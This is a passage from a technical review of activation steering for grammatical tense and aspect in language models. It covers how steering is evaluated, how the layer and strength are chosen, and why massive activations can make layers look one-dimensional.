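Brinkmann and colleagues introduced this method to score translations, using 64 examples per setting. They found that steering one grammatical property rarely affected others. This result is not comparable with the low selectivity for tense and aspect, because they defined selectivity as the share of sentences in which no other probe changed its label, whether or not the edit worked. Under that definition, an edit that does nothing counts as perfectly selective.

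The method still depends on a probe, and a probe that is accurate on ordinary sentences may make mistakes on steered ones. The training sentences had one verb each, while many outputs have several. The probe also takes the whole sentence as input, so it can respond to phrases like *next school year* as well as to verbs. One example of steering towards the future, *I'm going to the store to buy some milk*, may describe a future event, but its verb is in the present progressive.

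The probe and the steering vector could also share a bias, since both came from the same sentences. If topic had contaminated both, the vector might push the model to write about new policies, and the probe might classify sentences about policies as future. The probes' high accuracy on sentences from another source makes a large bias unlikely but does not rule out a smaller one.

#### Rules and taggers

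Classifying sentences by their verb forms with a program avoids this circularity. The first word of an English verb phrase determines the tense, so a grammatical tagger and a few rules could label most simple sentences. Klerings and colleagues already used a tagger to check whether each output had a verb.

Rules for scoring tense automatically need care. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a case in which a model received conflicting instructions to answer in the present tense and in the past tense. The researchers steered it towards the present-tense instruction, and their program classified any answer without past-tense verbs as present. With strong steering, the model sometimes avoided the past by writing in the future tense, and the program counted this as a success. Checking for present-tense verbs, instead of only for the absence of past-tense ones, would have caught the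 error.

#### Model judges

Another language model can also judge the text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a typical set-up for steering towards concepts. A Mistral model gives each text one score from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expresses the concept and another for its quality. The judge is instructed to go by meaning, not exact words. This suits topics but could mislabel tense, because a sentence like *Tomorrow I leave for Paris* has a future meaning and a present-tense verb. A judge of grammar therefore needs instructions to look at the form.

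In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) edited grammatical and other linguistic properties in Llama-3.1-8B. They set one sparse autoencoder feature at a time to a high value or to zero, and GPT-4o judged whether the target property had become more or less prominent in the text. As a control, they did the same with random features.

| Edit | Past-tense feature | Random features |
|---|---|---|
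| Strengthen: past tense more prominent | 12% | 4% |
| Remove: past tense less prominent | 48% | 44% |

Random edits did nearly as well, which shows why a judge needs a control. Without one, the 48% could be mistaken for a substantial effect. Jing and colleagues suggest that the edits made the text worse overall and that this affected GPT-4o's judgement. They also say that people could not easily see the effect of changing a single feature.

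They conclude that all six features they tested had clear causal effects, but this is too strong for the past tense. With about 50 trials per condition, success rates of 12% and 4% mean roughly 6 successes and 2, a difference that could easily be chance. "More prominent" is also an awkward measure for tense, because a sentence already in the past can hardly become more past.

#### Multiple-choice answers

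A multiple-choice test is easier to score, but it doesn't require the model to write a sentence. *TenseLoC* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 500 sentences per tense, such as *Yesterday, the dog ___ at the mailman*, with *barks*, *barked* and *will bark* as options. At the best settings in English, strengthening tense features from a sparse autoencoder raised accuracy from 39% to 50% for the present, from 76% to 85% for the future and from 81% to 84% for the past.

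Here the researchers steered towards the past tense when *yesterday* already called for *barked*. The model also had to produce only the letter of the right answer, so the test cannot detect topic shift or repetition. For both reasons, the gain of 11 points is weak evidence that the same edit could change the tense of a sentence the model writes itself.

#### Comparing with the correct sentence

The few-shot tasks allow a stricter test that Klerings and colleagues did not use. When a model has to repeat *It is snowing* and the target is the past tense, the ideal output is *It was snowing*. A program could generate this sentence in advance and compare the model's output with it. *It was a day* and *He had not thought about anything else* would then fail. Under the existing measures, both can count as successes because they have the right tense and a verb.

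Freely generated sentences have no single correct version, so people would have to check some of them. Klerings and colleagues examined outputs by hand but do not report success rates based on human labels. A modest sample would be enough to test the probe. If annotators who did not know the target tense or aspect labelled 200 outputs and disagreed with the probe on 5%, the true disagreement rate would probably be within about 3 percentage points of that. The annotators could also mark which sentences still make sense, which a tense probe and a limit on repeated words do not measure.

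## At which layer should the vector be added, and how strongly?

The best layer for steering tense or aspect depends on the model. Klerings and colleagues got their best results by steering at layers 34 to 59% of the way through Llama-3.1-8B, but 71 to 86% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B. The right strength depends on the layer. Activations tend to be longer in later layers, so a vector of fixed length makes up a smaller share of the activation there and has less effect.

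### Why very early and very late edits can fail

In a 32-layer model, an edit after layer 5 passes through 27 more layers, while an edit after layer 30 passes through only two. Later layers can turn a general past-tense signal into a specific word such as *was*, so an early edit leaves more layers to do this. But each later layer can also weaken the edit or cause unwanted side effects from it.

*Stories in Space* (2026) reports that adding a happiness probe's weight vector at a single layer, around layer 9, did not change the model's behaviour. Probes showed the effect at that layer, but it was gone a few layers later. The paper attributes this to self-repair, in which later layers undo a change. When a range of layers was edited instead, the effect lasted to the output.

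Alternatively, the signal may have survived but changed direction, so the later probes no longer detected it. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, found something like this when they trained steering vectors to improve mathematical reasoning. They added a vector at one layer of a Qwen2.5 maths model and measured how it changed the activations at each later layer. One layer on, the change pointed in nearly the same direction for every token, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the average change. The similarity then fell but stayed above 0.3, and it rose again near the end of the model. Yet the change at a later layer was almost at a right angle to the vector they had trained for that layer.

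Very late edits have a different weakness. No later layers process a vector added at the last layer, so it directly raises or lowers the scores of particular next tokens. In the maths model, the last-layer vector mainly made *To* more likely as the first word of the answer. Adding *To* to the prompt gave about 75% of the same improvement. A last-layer vector for past tense would probably behave similarly, making words like *was* more likely at every step, even where a noun should come next.

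A late edit can also fail because the model has already used the information. Lasri and colleagues found that BERT no longer needed the number information on the subject noun after layer 8. *Line of Sight* (2025) reports a similar limit in a model that processes images and text, where steering vectors added to the image tokens had less effect in deeper layers. The vectors may have been too small relative to the larger activations there, but replacing the activations of all image tokens with zeros also barely affected the coherence of the text after layer 12. By then, the model had already moved the information it needed to other tokens.

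The latest layer at which an edit works depends on the token being edited. Klerings and colleagues edited the last token, whose activation the model uses to choose the next word, so an edit at a later layer can still work there.

Middle layers seem like a natural compromise, and an early experiment supported them. Subramani and colleagues optimised vectors to make GPT-2 reproduce a sentence and scored the match with BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100. The score was 34 when they added the vector at the embedding layer, 100 at layer 6 or 7 of 12, and 7 just before the output. Other layers can also work. Sinii and colleagues found that trained vectors improved reasoning at most layers, though steering any single layer helped less than steering all of them together.

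### Why probe scores do not show the best layer

In most of the models that Li and Subramani tested, steering changed 98 to 100% of probe labels at every layer. These flip rates don't measure control over the model's output, so they don't show that the choice of layer is unimportant.

A simpler explanation for the flat curve is that the probe reads the edited activation at the same layer where the researchers added the vector, before any later layer has processed it. The edit therefore cannot fade before the probe reads it or come too late to affect the reading. When steering text, these two problems make some layers better than others.

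The steering vector's length also adjusts to depth automatically, because Li and Subramani computed a new vector and trained a new probe at each layer. If activations and the gaps between their class averages double in length from one layer to the next, the steering vector, which is the difference between those averages, doubles too. So if one layer's vector is long enough to move an activation across the probe's boundary, the next layer's vector will be as well.

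High probe accuracy does not identify the best layer either. In both models that Klerings and colleagues studied, probes for tense and aspect already had F1 scores above 0.90 at the embedding layer. In Qwen, past, present and future sentences also formed clear clusters at this layer, but the best layers for steering were at least 20 layers later.

### The best layers for tense and aspect

These are the settings with the highest efficacy in the search by Klerings and colleagues, for the method that only adds the target vector:

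| Task | Llama, tense | Llama, aspect | Qwen, tense | Qwen, aspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free sentence | layer 13, α = 5 | layer 19, α = 15 | layer 20, α = 100 | layer 21, α = 150 |
| Repetition | layer 11, α = 15 | layer 14, α = 15 | layer 22, α = 200 | layer 21, α = 200 |
| Temporal translation | layer 13, α = 5 | layer 18, α = 20 | layer 22, α = 200 | layer 22, α = 225 |

With the subtraction methods included, the best layers in Llama were 11 to 13 for tense and 14 to 19 for aspect. In Qwen, they were about 20 to 24 for both.

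Llama has 32 layers and Qwen has 28, so relative depth gives a fairer comparison. Dividing the layer number by the number of layers gives 34 to 41% for tense in Llama, 44 to 59% for aspect in Llama, and 71 to 86% for both in Qwen. (Some researchers number the layers from 0 and divide by the number of layers minus one, which would raise these figures by up to three percentage points.)

Steering in the middle layers would therefore work for Llama but miss the best layers for Qwen. Aspect doesn't always need a later layer than tense, since the two had nearly the same best layers in Qwen. The best layer also depends on the task. For aspect in Llama, it was layer 14 for repetition and layer 19 for free sentences.

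The best layer also depends on what the vector encodes. Nadaf's function vectors, which are meant to make a model perform a task, worked best at layers 2 to 8 in Llama. A model may need more layers to perform a task than to express a tense that the vector already encodes.

The best-scoring layers form a narrow band, but steering may work well over a wider one. A list of the best layers does not show how close the others came. Klerings and colleagues include a heatmap of efficacy at every layer and strength for Llama but not for Qwen. Small differences between neighbouring layers could also be due to chance. With 83 independent prompts, an efficacy of 94% would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so a layer that scored 90% might be just as good.

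For tense in Llama, the best layer was between 11 and 13 for all seven combinations of task and method. This clustering is unlikely to be an accident. The combinations share vectors and test sentences, so they are not seven independent results, but if all 32 layers worked about equally well, the best layers would probably be more spread out.

### Why the same strength means different things at different layers

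An activation's norm is its length. Each layer adds its update to the residual stream, and the norm of the sum tends to grow. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports that norms grew exponentially with depth in all the models tested, at different rates even within one model family.

Longer activations need stronger edits because of layer normalisation. Before each attention or MLP step, the model rescales the activation to a roughly standard length, so the edit's effect on that step depends on its size relative to the whole activation.

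Suppose that a researcher multiplies a past-tense vector of length 1 by an α of 10 and adds it at two layers. The average activation has a length of 50 at the first layer and 500 at the second:

| | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the activation | 50 | 500 |
| Length of the added vector | 10 | 10 |
| Added vector as a share of the activation | 20% | 2% |
| Past-tense component after rescaling to length 1 | 0.196 | 0.020 |

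The last row assumes that the vector is at a right angle to the activation. With the same α, the signal that reaches the next step is about ten times as strong at the first layer as at the second. The researcher would need an α of 100 at the second layer to match the first.

Klerings and colleagues found that the component of activations along the tense and aspect directions also grew roughly in proportion to the norm. If the present-tense component in the example is always 5% of the activation's norm, its length is 2.5 at the first layer and 25 at the second. A past-tense vector of length 10 is then four times as long as the present-tense component at the first layer, but less than half as long at the second.

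This helps explain why the best strengths were 5 to 25 in Llama and 100 to 250 in Qwen, where norms were generally higher. A fair comparison would divide each strength by the norm at the layer where it was used, so the raw strengths don't show that Qwen is ten times harder to steer.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, gives a formula for this:

relative strength = length of the added vector ÷ average length of unsteered activations at that layer

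*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses a similar measure but applies it to each token separately. If α is 0.2, the added vector is 20% as long as the activation of the token being edited. The two measures can differ a lot when some tokens have much larger activations than others.

### How strong is too strong?

Relative strength compares the size of the edit with the size of the activation, but not with the natural difference between two classes. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) reports the lengths of both the activation and this difference for a Qwen model that processes images and text. At layers 22 to 24, the average activation had a length of 244 to 391, while the difference of means between frightening and neutral scenes had a length of 33 to 59. A vector as long as the activation would therefore have been about seven times as long as the natural difference.

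These figures give a rough idea of how large the edits to Qwen2.5-7B may have been, though they come from a different model and feature. If Qwen2.5-7B's activations had similar lengths at those layers, an α of 200 would be 51 to 82% of the activation's length. If the gap between tenses were also 33 to 59, the edit would be about three to six times that gap. Edits of that size could push activations well outside their normal range, which might contribute to the topic shifts in the generated sentences.

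Weaker edits than Klerings and colleagues tried might have worked as well or better. For Qwen's repetition and translation tasks, they tried strengths from 200 to 800, and 200 was the best in at least nine of the 12 combinations of task, property and method. Llama's best strength for tense in temporal translation, 5, was also the lowest in its range.

The best α depends on the task as well as the depth. Klerings and colleagues conclude that it tends to increase with depth in both models. Yet for tense in Llama, the best settings were an α of 15 at layer 11 for repetition and 5 at layer 13 for the other two tasks. Repetition probably needs a stronger edit because its prompt makes the original tense more likely. Over a few layers, this can affect the best α more than the growth in norms does.

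Very large strengths eventually make the model ignore the sentence. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) proves part of the reason. The activation after the last layer is:

final activation = activation at the edited layer + α × steering vector + updates from later layers

Layer normalisation limits the total size of the later updates, however large α becomes. Suppose the steering vector has length 1 and everything else in the activation has a combined length of at most 300. The rest of the activation can easily outweigh the edit when α is 30, but when α is 3,000 the edit is at least ten times as long as the rest. After the final normalisation, the activation then points almost entirely along the steering vector, so the model prefers nearly the same next words in every context and would repeat itself.

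Matching the relative strength does not guarantee the same result at every layer. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested sparse autoencoder features at strengths scaled by the activation norm. In a model with 2 billion parameters, the norm rose from about 75 at layer 22 to about 188 at layer 24, so the added vectors became about 2.5 times as long while their share of the activation stayed the same. Steering at layer 24 made the text incoherent. There may have been too few layers left to dampen the edit, or a few very large values may have raised the norm, making it a poor guide to the size of the features that matter.

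At layer 36 of a 9-billion-parameter model, 86% of the way through, most features by contrast needed a stronger edit than the largest one tested. The norm is therefore a good starting point when searching for the right strength, but researchers still have to check the generated text.

### What research on other steering targets adds

Most research on choosing a layer studies personas, flattery, refusals and similar behaviour, not grammar. The layers that work best for these behaviours may not work best for tense or number, but the research does show that a single choice of layer can be unreliable.

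*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) compares the best layers for four targets in three models:

| Target | Qwen | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 21 | 16 | 15 |
| Flattery | 14 | 14 | 19 |
| Toxicity | 10 | 20 | 21 |
| Refusal | 20 | 10 | 8 |

The best layers for toxicity and refusal come in opposite orders in Qwen and Llama, so a good layer for one target cannot be reused for another. Even the best layer can work poorly. Steering at layer 20, the best layer for refusal in Qwen, moved the model away from the target on 71% of inputs.

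Adding the vector at the wrong layer can reduce performance. In an example from *TopoSteer* (2026), a difference-of-means vector improved performance when added at layer 15 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Steering at early layers had little effect, and steering at some other layers made performance worse than no steering. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) concludes that testing only one fixed layer can make steering look unreliable when a strong edit exists at another layer.

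That paper also proposes a way to narrow the search before steering. At each layer, the method subtracts one activation from the other for each pair of contrasting examples and checks whether the differences point in similar directions. Layers where they did were more likely to be good for steering. Researchers could try this for tense with pairs such as *she drove her car* and *she drives her car*. But if tense is as consistent across layers as the probe results suggest, the method may rate too many layers as promising.

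#### Does each input need its own layer?

In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) looked for the best layer for each question. They used 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviour and scored steering by how steeply a model's preference for the target answer rose as the steering strength increased. On average, the best layer for a question was 3.8 layers away from the best fixed layer in the 32-layer Llama-2-7B and 6.5 layers away in the 40-layer Qwen-1.5-14B. Using the best layer for every question improved the score by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen.

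These gains are upper limits, because choosing the highest of 32 or 40 scores for each question can only match or beat a fixed layer, and some of the highest scores will be partly luck. But a small network that predicted the layer from the question also beat fixed layers on new questions, so at least some of the variation in the best layer was real.

The best layer for steering tense or aspect may also differ from sentence to sentence. Klerings and colleagues report one best layer for each combination of task, property and method, so their results do not show whether short forms like *drives* and long ones like *has been driving* need different layers.

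#### Does the choice survive small changes in wording?

Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, tested LayerNavigator, a method for choosing a layer without trying the vector at each one. It scores each layer on how well two classes of activations separate and how consistently the differences between paired examples point in the same direction. They ran it on questions about six personas, then changed the questions in ways meant to preserve their meaning, by swapping in synonyms, adding typos or replacing words with ones that BERT suggested.

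According to the paper's abstract, the selected layer shifted by up to 17 layers, but the detailed results include larger shifts. With a vector from a trained probe, the selected layer for one persona in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, moved by an average of 21 layers across the three kinds of change. For difference-of-means vectors, the shift averaged about 5 layers over all models and personas, with a maximum of about 11.

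A large shift in the selected layer does not necessarily make steering worse, because a tiny change can switch the selection between two distant layers with almost equal scores. So Le and Le also steered at every layer to find the one that worked best. For differences of means in Qwen3-14B, the layer selected from the original questions was within 4 positions of the best one for all six personas. With the changed questions, the distance grew to between 6 and 17. In some other models, it shrank for certain personas.

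The test's changes in wording were also harsher than ordinary variation, because the researchers searched for changes that made steering fail. Nobody has run the same test for grammatical features. Such a test would need more care, since a typo in *walked* could remove the ending that marks the past tense.

#### Testing the chosen setting on new examples

Raj used a procedure that would also suit grammar. For each of seven behaviours in four models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, he first tried every layer with one positive and one negative strength. He then tested the nine layers around the best one more closely and chose a layer. For that layer, he chose the strength that changed the behaviour most without lowering scores on three general knowledge and reasoning tests by more than a set amount. Finally, he tested this layer and strength on new examples without further adjustment.

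The effects on behaviour mostly carried over to the new examples, but the damage sometimes exceeded the permitted limit. When the permitted loss was 1 percentage point, only 37.5% of the settings both changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit. When it was 3 points, 72.7% did.

To apply this to tense, researchers could choose the layer and strength on one set of prompts and measure efficacy on another. They could limit how much the edit changes a sentence's aspect, topic and fluency, instead of limiting the loss on knowledge tests.

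## Does low dimensionality in a layer make steering fail?

Low dimensionality in a layer probably does not make steering fail. Li and Subramani state that steering works less well in layers that strongly compress their activations, meaning that a few directions account for most of the differences between words, but their results do not fit this claim. A few extremely large values can also make a layer look compressed when almost all of its activations are spread over many dimensions.

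### Two ways to count dimensions

An activation in Qwen2.5-1.5B has 1,536 numbers, but the activations for real words vary more in some directions than in others. Principal component analysis (PCA) measures how uneven this variation is. It subtracts the average activation, then finds the direction along which the activations vary most, which is the first principal component. Each later component is the direction with the most remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones.

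The linear effective dimensionality is the number of components that it takes to reach a chosen share of the variance. For a share of 90%, it is the smallest k for which:

(variance along the first k components) ÷ (total variance) ≥ 0.9

If 1,000 independent dimensions each have a variance of 1, explaining 90% of the total variance takes 900 components. Raising the variance of one dimension to 9,000 reduces that number to one.

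Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe a cloud of points locally. Points on a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one number gives a point's position along the curve, but PCA needs two components for them. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, use a method called Two-NN, which compares each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

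intrinsic dimension ≈ 1 ÷ average of ln(distance to second-nearest neighbour ÷ distance to nearest neighbour)

The more dimensions a cloud has, the more similar these two distances tend to be. An average logarithm of 0.5 gives an estimate of 2 dimensions, and an average of 0.1 gives 10.

A single extreme outlier can dominate the total variance and reduce the PCA count to 1, but it barely changes the Two-NN estimate because it affects few of the distance ratios. Li and Subramani call their results "intrinsic dimensionality", but they measured linear effective dimensionality, because they counted principal components.

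### How compressed are the layers?

The table shows how many components Li and Subramani needed to explain 90% of the variance. The last column lists the drops in flip rate they reported in either version of their paper.

| Model | Numbers per token | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer | Reported drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 402 | 1 | 3 | None |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 838 | 1 | 914 | None |
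| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1,952 | 1 | 1,925 | None |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 835 | 1 | 452 | About 10% depth (2025 version) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 1,129 | 794 | 611 | None |
| DeBERTa-v3-Large | 1,024 | 688 | 635 | 423 | About 75% depth (2026 version) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 1,772 | 2,279 | 1,550 | None |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,722 | 2,051 | 1,119 | None |

Li and Subramani report that dimensionality declines gradually with depth in BERT, DeBERTa, Gemma and Llama, while a single component explains most of the variance in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5, Pythia and OLMo-2. In the table, however, OLMo-2's middle layer needs 2,279 components, which does not fit that description. Other layers near the middle may be more compressed, but the table does not show them.

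Whether a layer counts as compressed can also depend on the variance threshold the researcher chooses. In Llama-3.1-8B, the number of components needed for 50% of the variance falls from 373 to 240 to 35, while the number needed for 90% rises from 1,722 to 2,051 and then falls to 1,119. Gemma's middle layer needs only 8 components for 50% of the variance but 794 for 90%. GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5-1.5B are clearer cases because one component is enough at either threshold.

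### The claim against the results

If compression made steering fail, the most compressed models should have lower flip rates. GPT-2, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-1.5B are equally compressed at the middle layer by this measure, but only the Qwen2.5 models had lower flip rates, and only in the version that used an MLP probe. The only exception named in the 2026 version is DeBERTa, which is in the gradually declining group and needs 635 of a possible 1,024 components at its middle layer.

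Low dimensionality also doesn't explain where the flip rate drops in Qwen2.5. The flip rate had recovered by the middle layer, where one component explains 90% of the variance.

In the October 2025 version, Li and Subramani attribute the drop in Qwen2.5 to its compressed layers, but they also write that low dimensionality means steering vectors "can more effectively manipulate model behavior by targeting dominant directions". In the appendix, they conclude that models with compressed middle layers are "more susceptible to activation interventions". Because their account predicts both better and worse steering, it cannot explain the drop.

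There is also no obvious reason why compression should stop a linear probe from changing its label, because the shift in the probe's scores does not depend on how many components describe the layer. Compression could matter indirectly, for example by making the averages harder to estimate, but then it should matter in GPT-2 and Pythia too.

### How a few words can make a layer look one-dimensional

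The most likely cause of the very low counts is massive activations. A massive activation is a single number inside an activation vector that is far larger than the others. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which named the phenomenon, roughly defines it as an absolute value above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In Llama-2-7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues found at most four such values among about 40,000 numbers. The largest was about 2,000, or 10,000 times the median.

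Massive activations occur in a few fixed dimensions and mostly at particular tokens. Sun and colleagues found them only at the first token of the input in GPT-2 and Llama-2-13B. In Llama-2-7B, they also appeared at the first full stop or line break. In some other models, they also appeared at words with little meaning, such as *and* and *of*.

The model relies on these values as constants, since they hardly depend on the text. Replacing the four values in Llama-2-7B with their averages left the model's mean accuracy on five tests at 68.9%, while setting them to zero reduced it to 36.8%.

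#### The arithmetic

Suppose that activations have 1,000 independent dimensions, each with a variance of 1. As in the earlier example, it takes 900 components to explain 90% of the variance. Now suppose that one token in 1,000 has the value 8,000 in one dimension. The average in that dimension rises to about 8, and its variance becomes roughly:

8,000² ÷ 1,000 − 8² ≈ 63,900

The other 999 dimensions still have a combined variance of 999, so this one dimension accounts for about 98% of the total. The linear effective dimensionality has dropped from 900 to 1, but the other 999 tokens are unchanged, so a steering vector for tense would work on them as before.

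The figure of 8,000 is realistic, since Li and Subramani found maximum values of about that size in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama. If the unusual token had a value of 35 instead, it would add only about 1.2 to the variance of its dimension, or about 0.1% of the total.

#### Removing the massive activation

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a general version of this result. They looked at all the activations for one input and asked how much of their total squared length lies along a single direction. If the first token is much longer than the rest, one direction must carry at least this share:

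(first token's squared length) ÷ (sum of all tokens' squared lengths)

With the numbers from the example, the minimum is again about 98%. Across six models, compression began in the same layers where the first token's length jumped. The change in length had a correlation of −0.9 with the change in an entropy score that approaches zero when one direction dominates.

In Llama-3-8B, the first layer's MLP update to the first token creates the massive activation. To test the cause directly, they removed this update, and the entropy score stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. In Qwen2-7B and Pythia-410M, the massive activation develops in more than one step. Blocking one step reduced the compression, and blocking all of them eliminated it.

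The same intervention usually removed attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention but carry little useful content. When an attention head has no useful update to make, it can attend to a sink and leave the residual stream almost unchanged. The massive activation helps mark the token as a sink.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also trained linear probes to classify text and found that the probes worked best between 25% and 75% of the model's depth, where compression was strongest. They suggest that compression helps by concentrating useful features in fewer directions. But if the compression comes from one token, we can infer little from it about how the other tokens' features are arranged. The result does show that a linear method can find information in a layer with a low overall dimensionality score.

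#### Why Llama looks different

Llama-3-8B was strongly compressed in these experiments, but Llama-3.1-8B needs 2,051 components in Li and Subramani's table. The two models are closely related, so the difference probably comes from which tokens the researchers included.

Li and Subramani ran each sentence through the model separately and kept only the activations of nouns, verbs and adjectives. Llama's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, puts a special start token before the sentence by default. The massive activation can occur on that token, which the analysis excludes because it is not a word. The tokenizers of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 add no start token by default, so the first token is part of the first word. If that word is a noun, verb or adjective, its massive activation can enter the data.

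A few such words are enough to make one dimension dominate the variance. The English data contain about 6.5 analysed words per sentence. If one sentence in five begins with an analysed word that is a single token, about 3% of the activations come from the first position. If one dimension in the example had a value of 8,000 at those words, it would account for more than 99.9% of the variance.

OLMo-2 needs a different explanation, because its tokenizer does not add a start token by default either. Unlike most current models, it normalises the output of each attention and MLP step before adding it to the residual stream, which may prevent very large values from forming. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found that changing where a model normalises its activations can suppress massive activations.

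#### Are the large values in every token?

*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports instead that massive activations in Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 are present in each token's activation and grow with model size. If so, massive activations would not be specific to the first word of a sentence.

PCA subtracts the average first, so a value that is identical in every token cannot lower the PCA count, but a large value that fluctuates slightly can. In Llama-2-7B, the largest value averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, or about 5.5%. If every token had a value near 8,000 that varied by the same percentage, the standard deviation would be about 440. The variance of that dimension would be about 195,000, which would again account for more than 99% of the total variance.

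Both accounts can explain a count of 1, but leaving out the first token of each sentence should help distinguish them. If the large values occur mainly at the first token, the middle-layer count for Qwen2.5-1.5B should rise from 1 to several hundred. If they occur at every token, the count should stay at 1 until the researcher removes the dominant dimension. In either case, the low count does not show that the other 1,535 dimensions have lost their information.

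### Does the drop in Qwen2.5 coincide with massive activations?

Massive activations typically appear suddenly, stay nearly constant through the middle of the network and disappear near the end, a pattern Sun and colleagues traced in their 2026 paper. One or two early MLPs add the extreme values, and the residual stream carries them forward. Later updates to those dimensions are usually hundreds or thousands of times smaller, until one or more of the last layers add similar values with the opposite sign.

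In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the massive activations appear at layers 4 and 5 (14 to 18% depth) and disappear at layers 27 and 28. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that they start at the same two layers in the closely related Qwen2-7B. The flip rate dropped at about 10% depth, or around layer 3, so the drop seems to come slightly before the massive activations appear. A different way of numbering layers could account for part of this gap.

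There is no published onset for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smaller model in the table, and the onset differs between models. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) places the jump in Qwen3-4B at about layer 7 of 36, or 19% depth. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that in other models, such as Microsoft's Phi-2, the values build up gradually over many layers.

Even if the flip rate started to drop at exactly the layer where the massive activations appear, this would not support the compression claim, because the massive activations last much longer than the drop. If they made steering fail, the flip rate in Qwen2.5-7B should stay low from layer 4 or 5 until almost the end of the network. The sudden change when they appear might disturb the probe for a layer or two, but that would not be an effect of low dimensionality.

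Some of the drop could also come from poor MLP probes, if they were still unreliable at 10% depth. At the start of the network, the probes identified inflection correctly in only 67% of cases in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 60% in its instruction-tuned version, compared with 90 to 94% in every other model with a reported result. By 25% depth, accuracy in the two Qwen models had risen to 96% and 92%.

Text generation is stronger evidence against the claim. Klerings and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B most successfully at about layers 20 to 24, well inside the range where the model has massive activations. Their best layers for Llama are probably inside such a range too, since Llama-3-8B has a massive activation on its start token in almost every layer. Arora and colleagues used differences of means to change the next verb in Pythia-6.9B. They averaged over all layers, so their result doesn't show the effect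 in the compressed layers alone, but it would be surprising if most of those layers were hard to steer.

### How massive activations could still spoil a steering vector

Massive activations can interfere with steering without making the whole layer hard to steer. The most direct problem affects only the token that carries the large value. If that token's activation has a length of 8,000, adding a steering vector of length 10 has almost no effect after layer normalisation. This cannot explain the drop of 30 to 40 percentage points in Qwen2.5. Even if steering failed for every first word, and such words made up 3% of the test set, the flip rate would fall by only 3 points.

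A contaminated average is a more serious problem, because it affects every word. Suppose that 4% of singular nouns and 2% of past-tense verbs occur at the first token, where one dimension has the value 8,000. The difference between the class averages then includes:

(0.04 − 0.02) × 8,000 = 160

If the real grammatical difference has a length of 20, most of the steering vector encodes position in the sentence. Adding the vector to a verb in the middle of a sentence moves the activation by 160 along a dimension where ordinary words have values near zero. A linear probe's label can still change if the probe gives that dimension almost no weight. An MLP probe, or the rest of the language model, might respond unpredictably to a value that did not occur in its training.

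This contamination could have contributed to the drop in Qwen2.5, which appeared with an MLP probe. But it doesn't fully explain the drop, because the same contamination should occur in GPT-2 and Pythia, and neither had a reported drop.

Averages over whole sentences can have a similar problem. Klerings and colleagues divided each sentence's summed activations by the square root of its length, so a first token with a value of 8,000 would contribute 4,000 in a four-token sentence but only about 3,270 in a six-token sentence. Their covariance correction probably limits the effect, because it gives little weight to dimensions that vary a lot. For a plain difference of means, the simplest precaution is to leave out the first token and any others with massive activations.

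### Three kinds of dimensionality

The compression claim is based on the dimensionality of a layer, which is not the same as the dimensionality of grammar. At least three quantities could matter for steering, and they can differ greatly at the same layer.

The first is the dimensionality of all the activations, which Li and Subramani measured. It reflects everything that varies between words, including their meaning, their position in the sentence and any massive activations.

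The second is the dimensionality of the grammatical subspace, the directions that distinguish the grammatical categories. The averages of eight inflection categories span at most seven dimensions, and those of three tenses at most two. This limit is the same whether the layer as a whole needs one component or 2,051. A model may encode a category in more directions than its average shows, as BERT does with number, but the subspace can still be a tiny part of the layer.

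In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the dominant component explains 90% of the variance, but most of the information about inflection must lie outside it. The formula for the linear probe in Li and Subramani's paper has no constant term, so a probe limited to one dimension could output just two of the eight labels, one for positive values and one for negative values. Its accuracy could not exceed about 55%, the combined share of singular nouns and base verbs. Averaged over all layers, the actual probes identified 97% of plurals and 94% of past forms. Selectivity for inflection was 0.589 at the middle layer, the highest of the five reported depths.

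The third quantity is the dimensionality of the differences between the activations of paired examples, such as *she drives her car* minus *she drove her car*. These differences can have few dimensions even when the activations have many, because subtraction cancels the content the pair shares. This quantity is more relevant to steering, but it still matters less than whether the differences point the same way.

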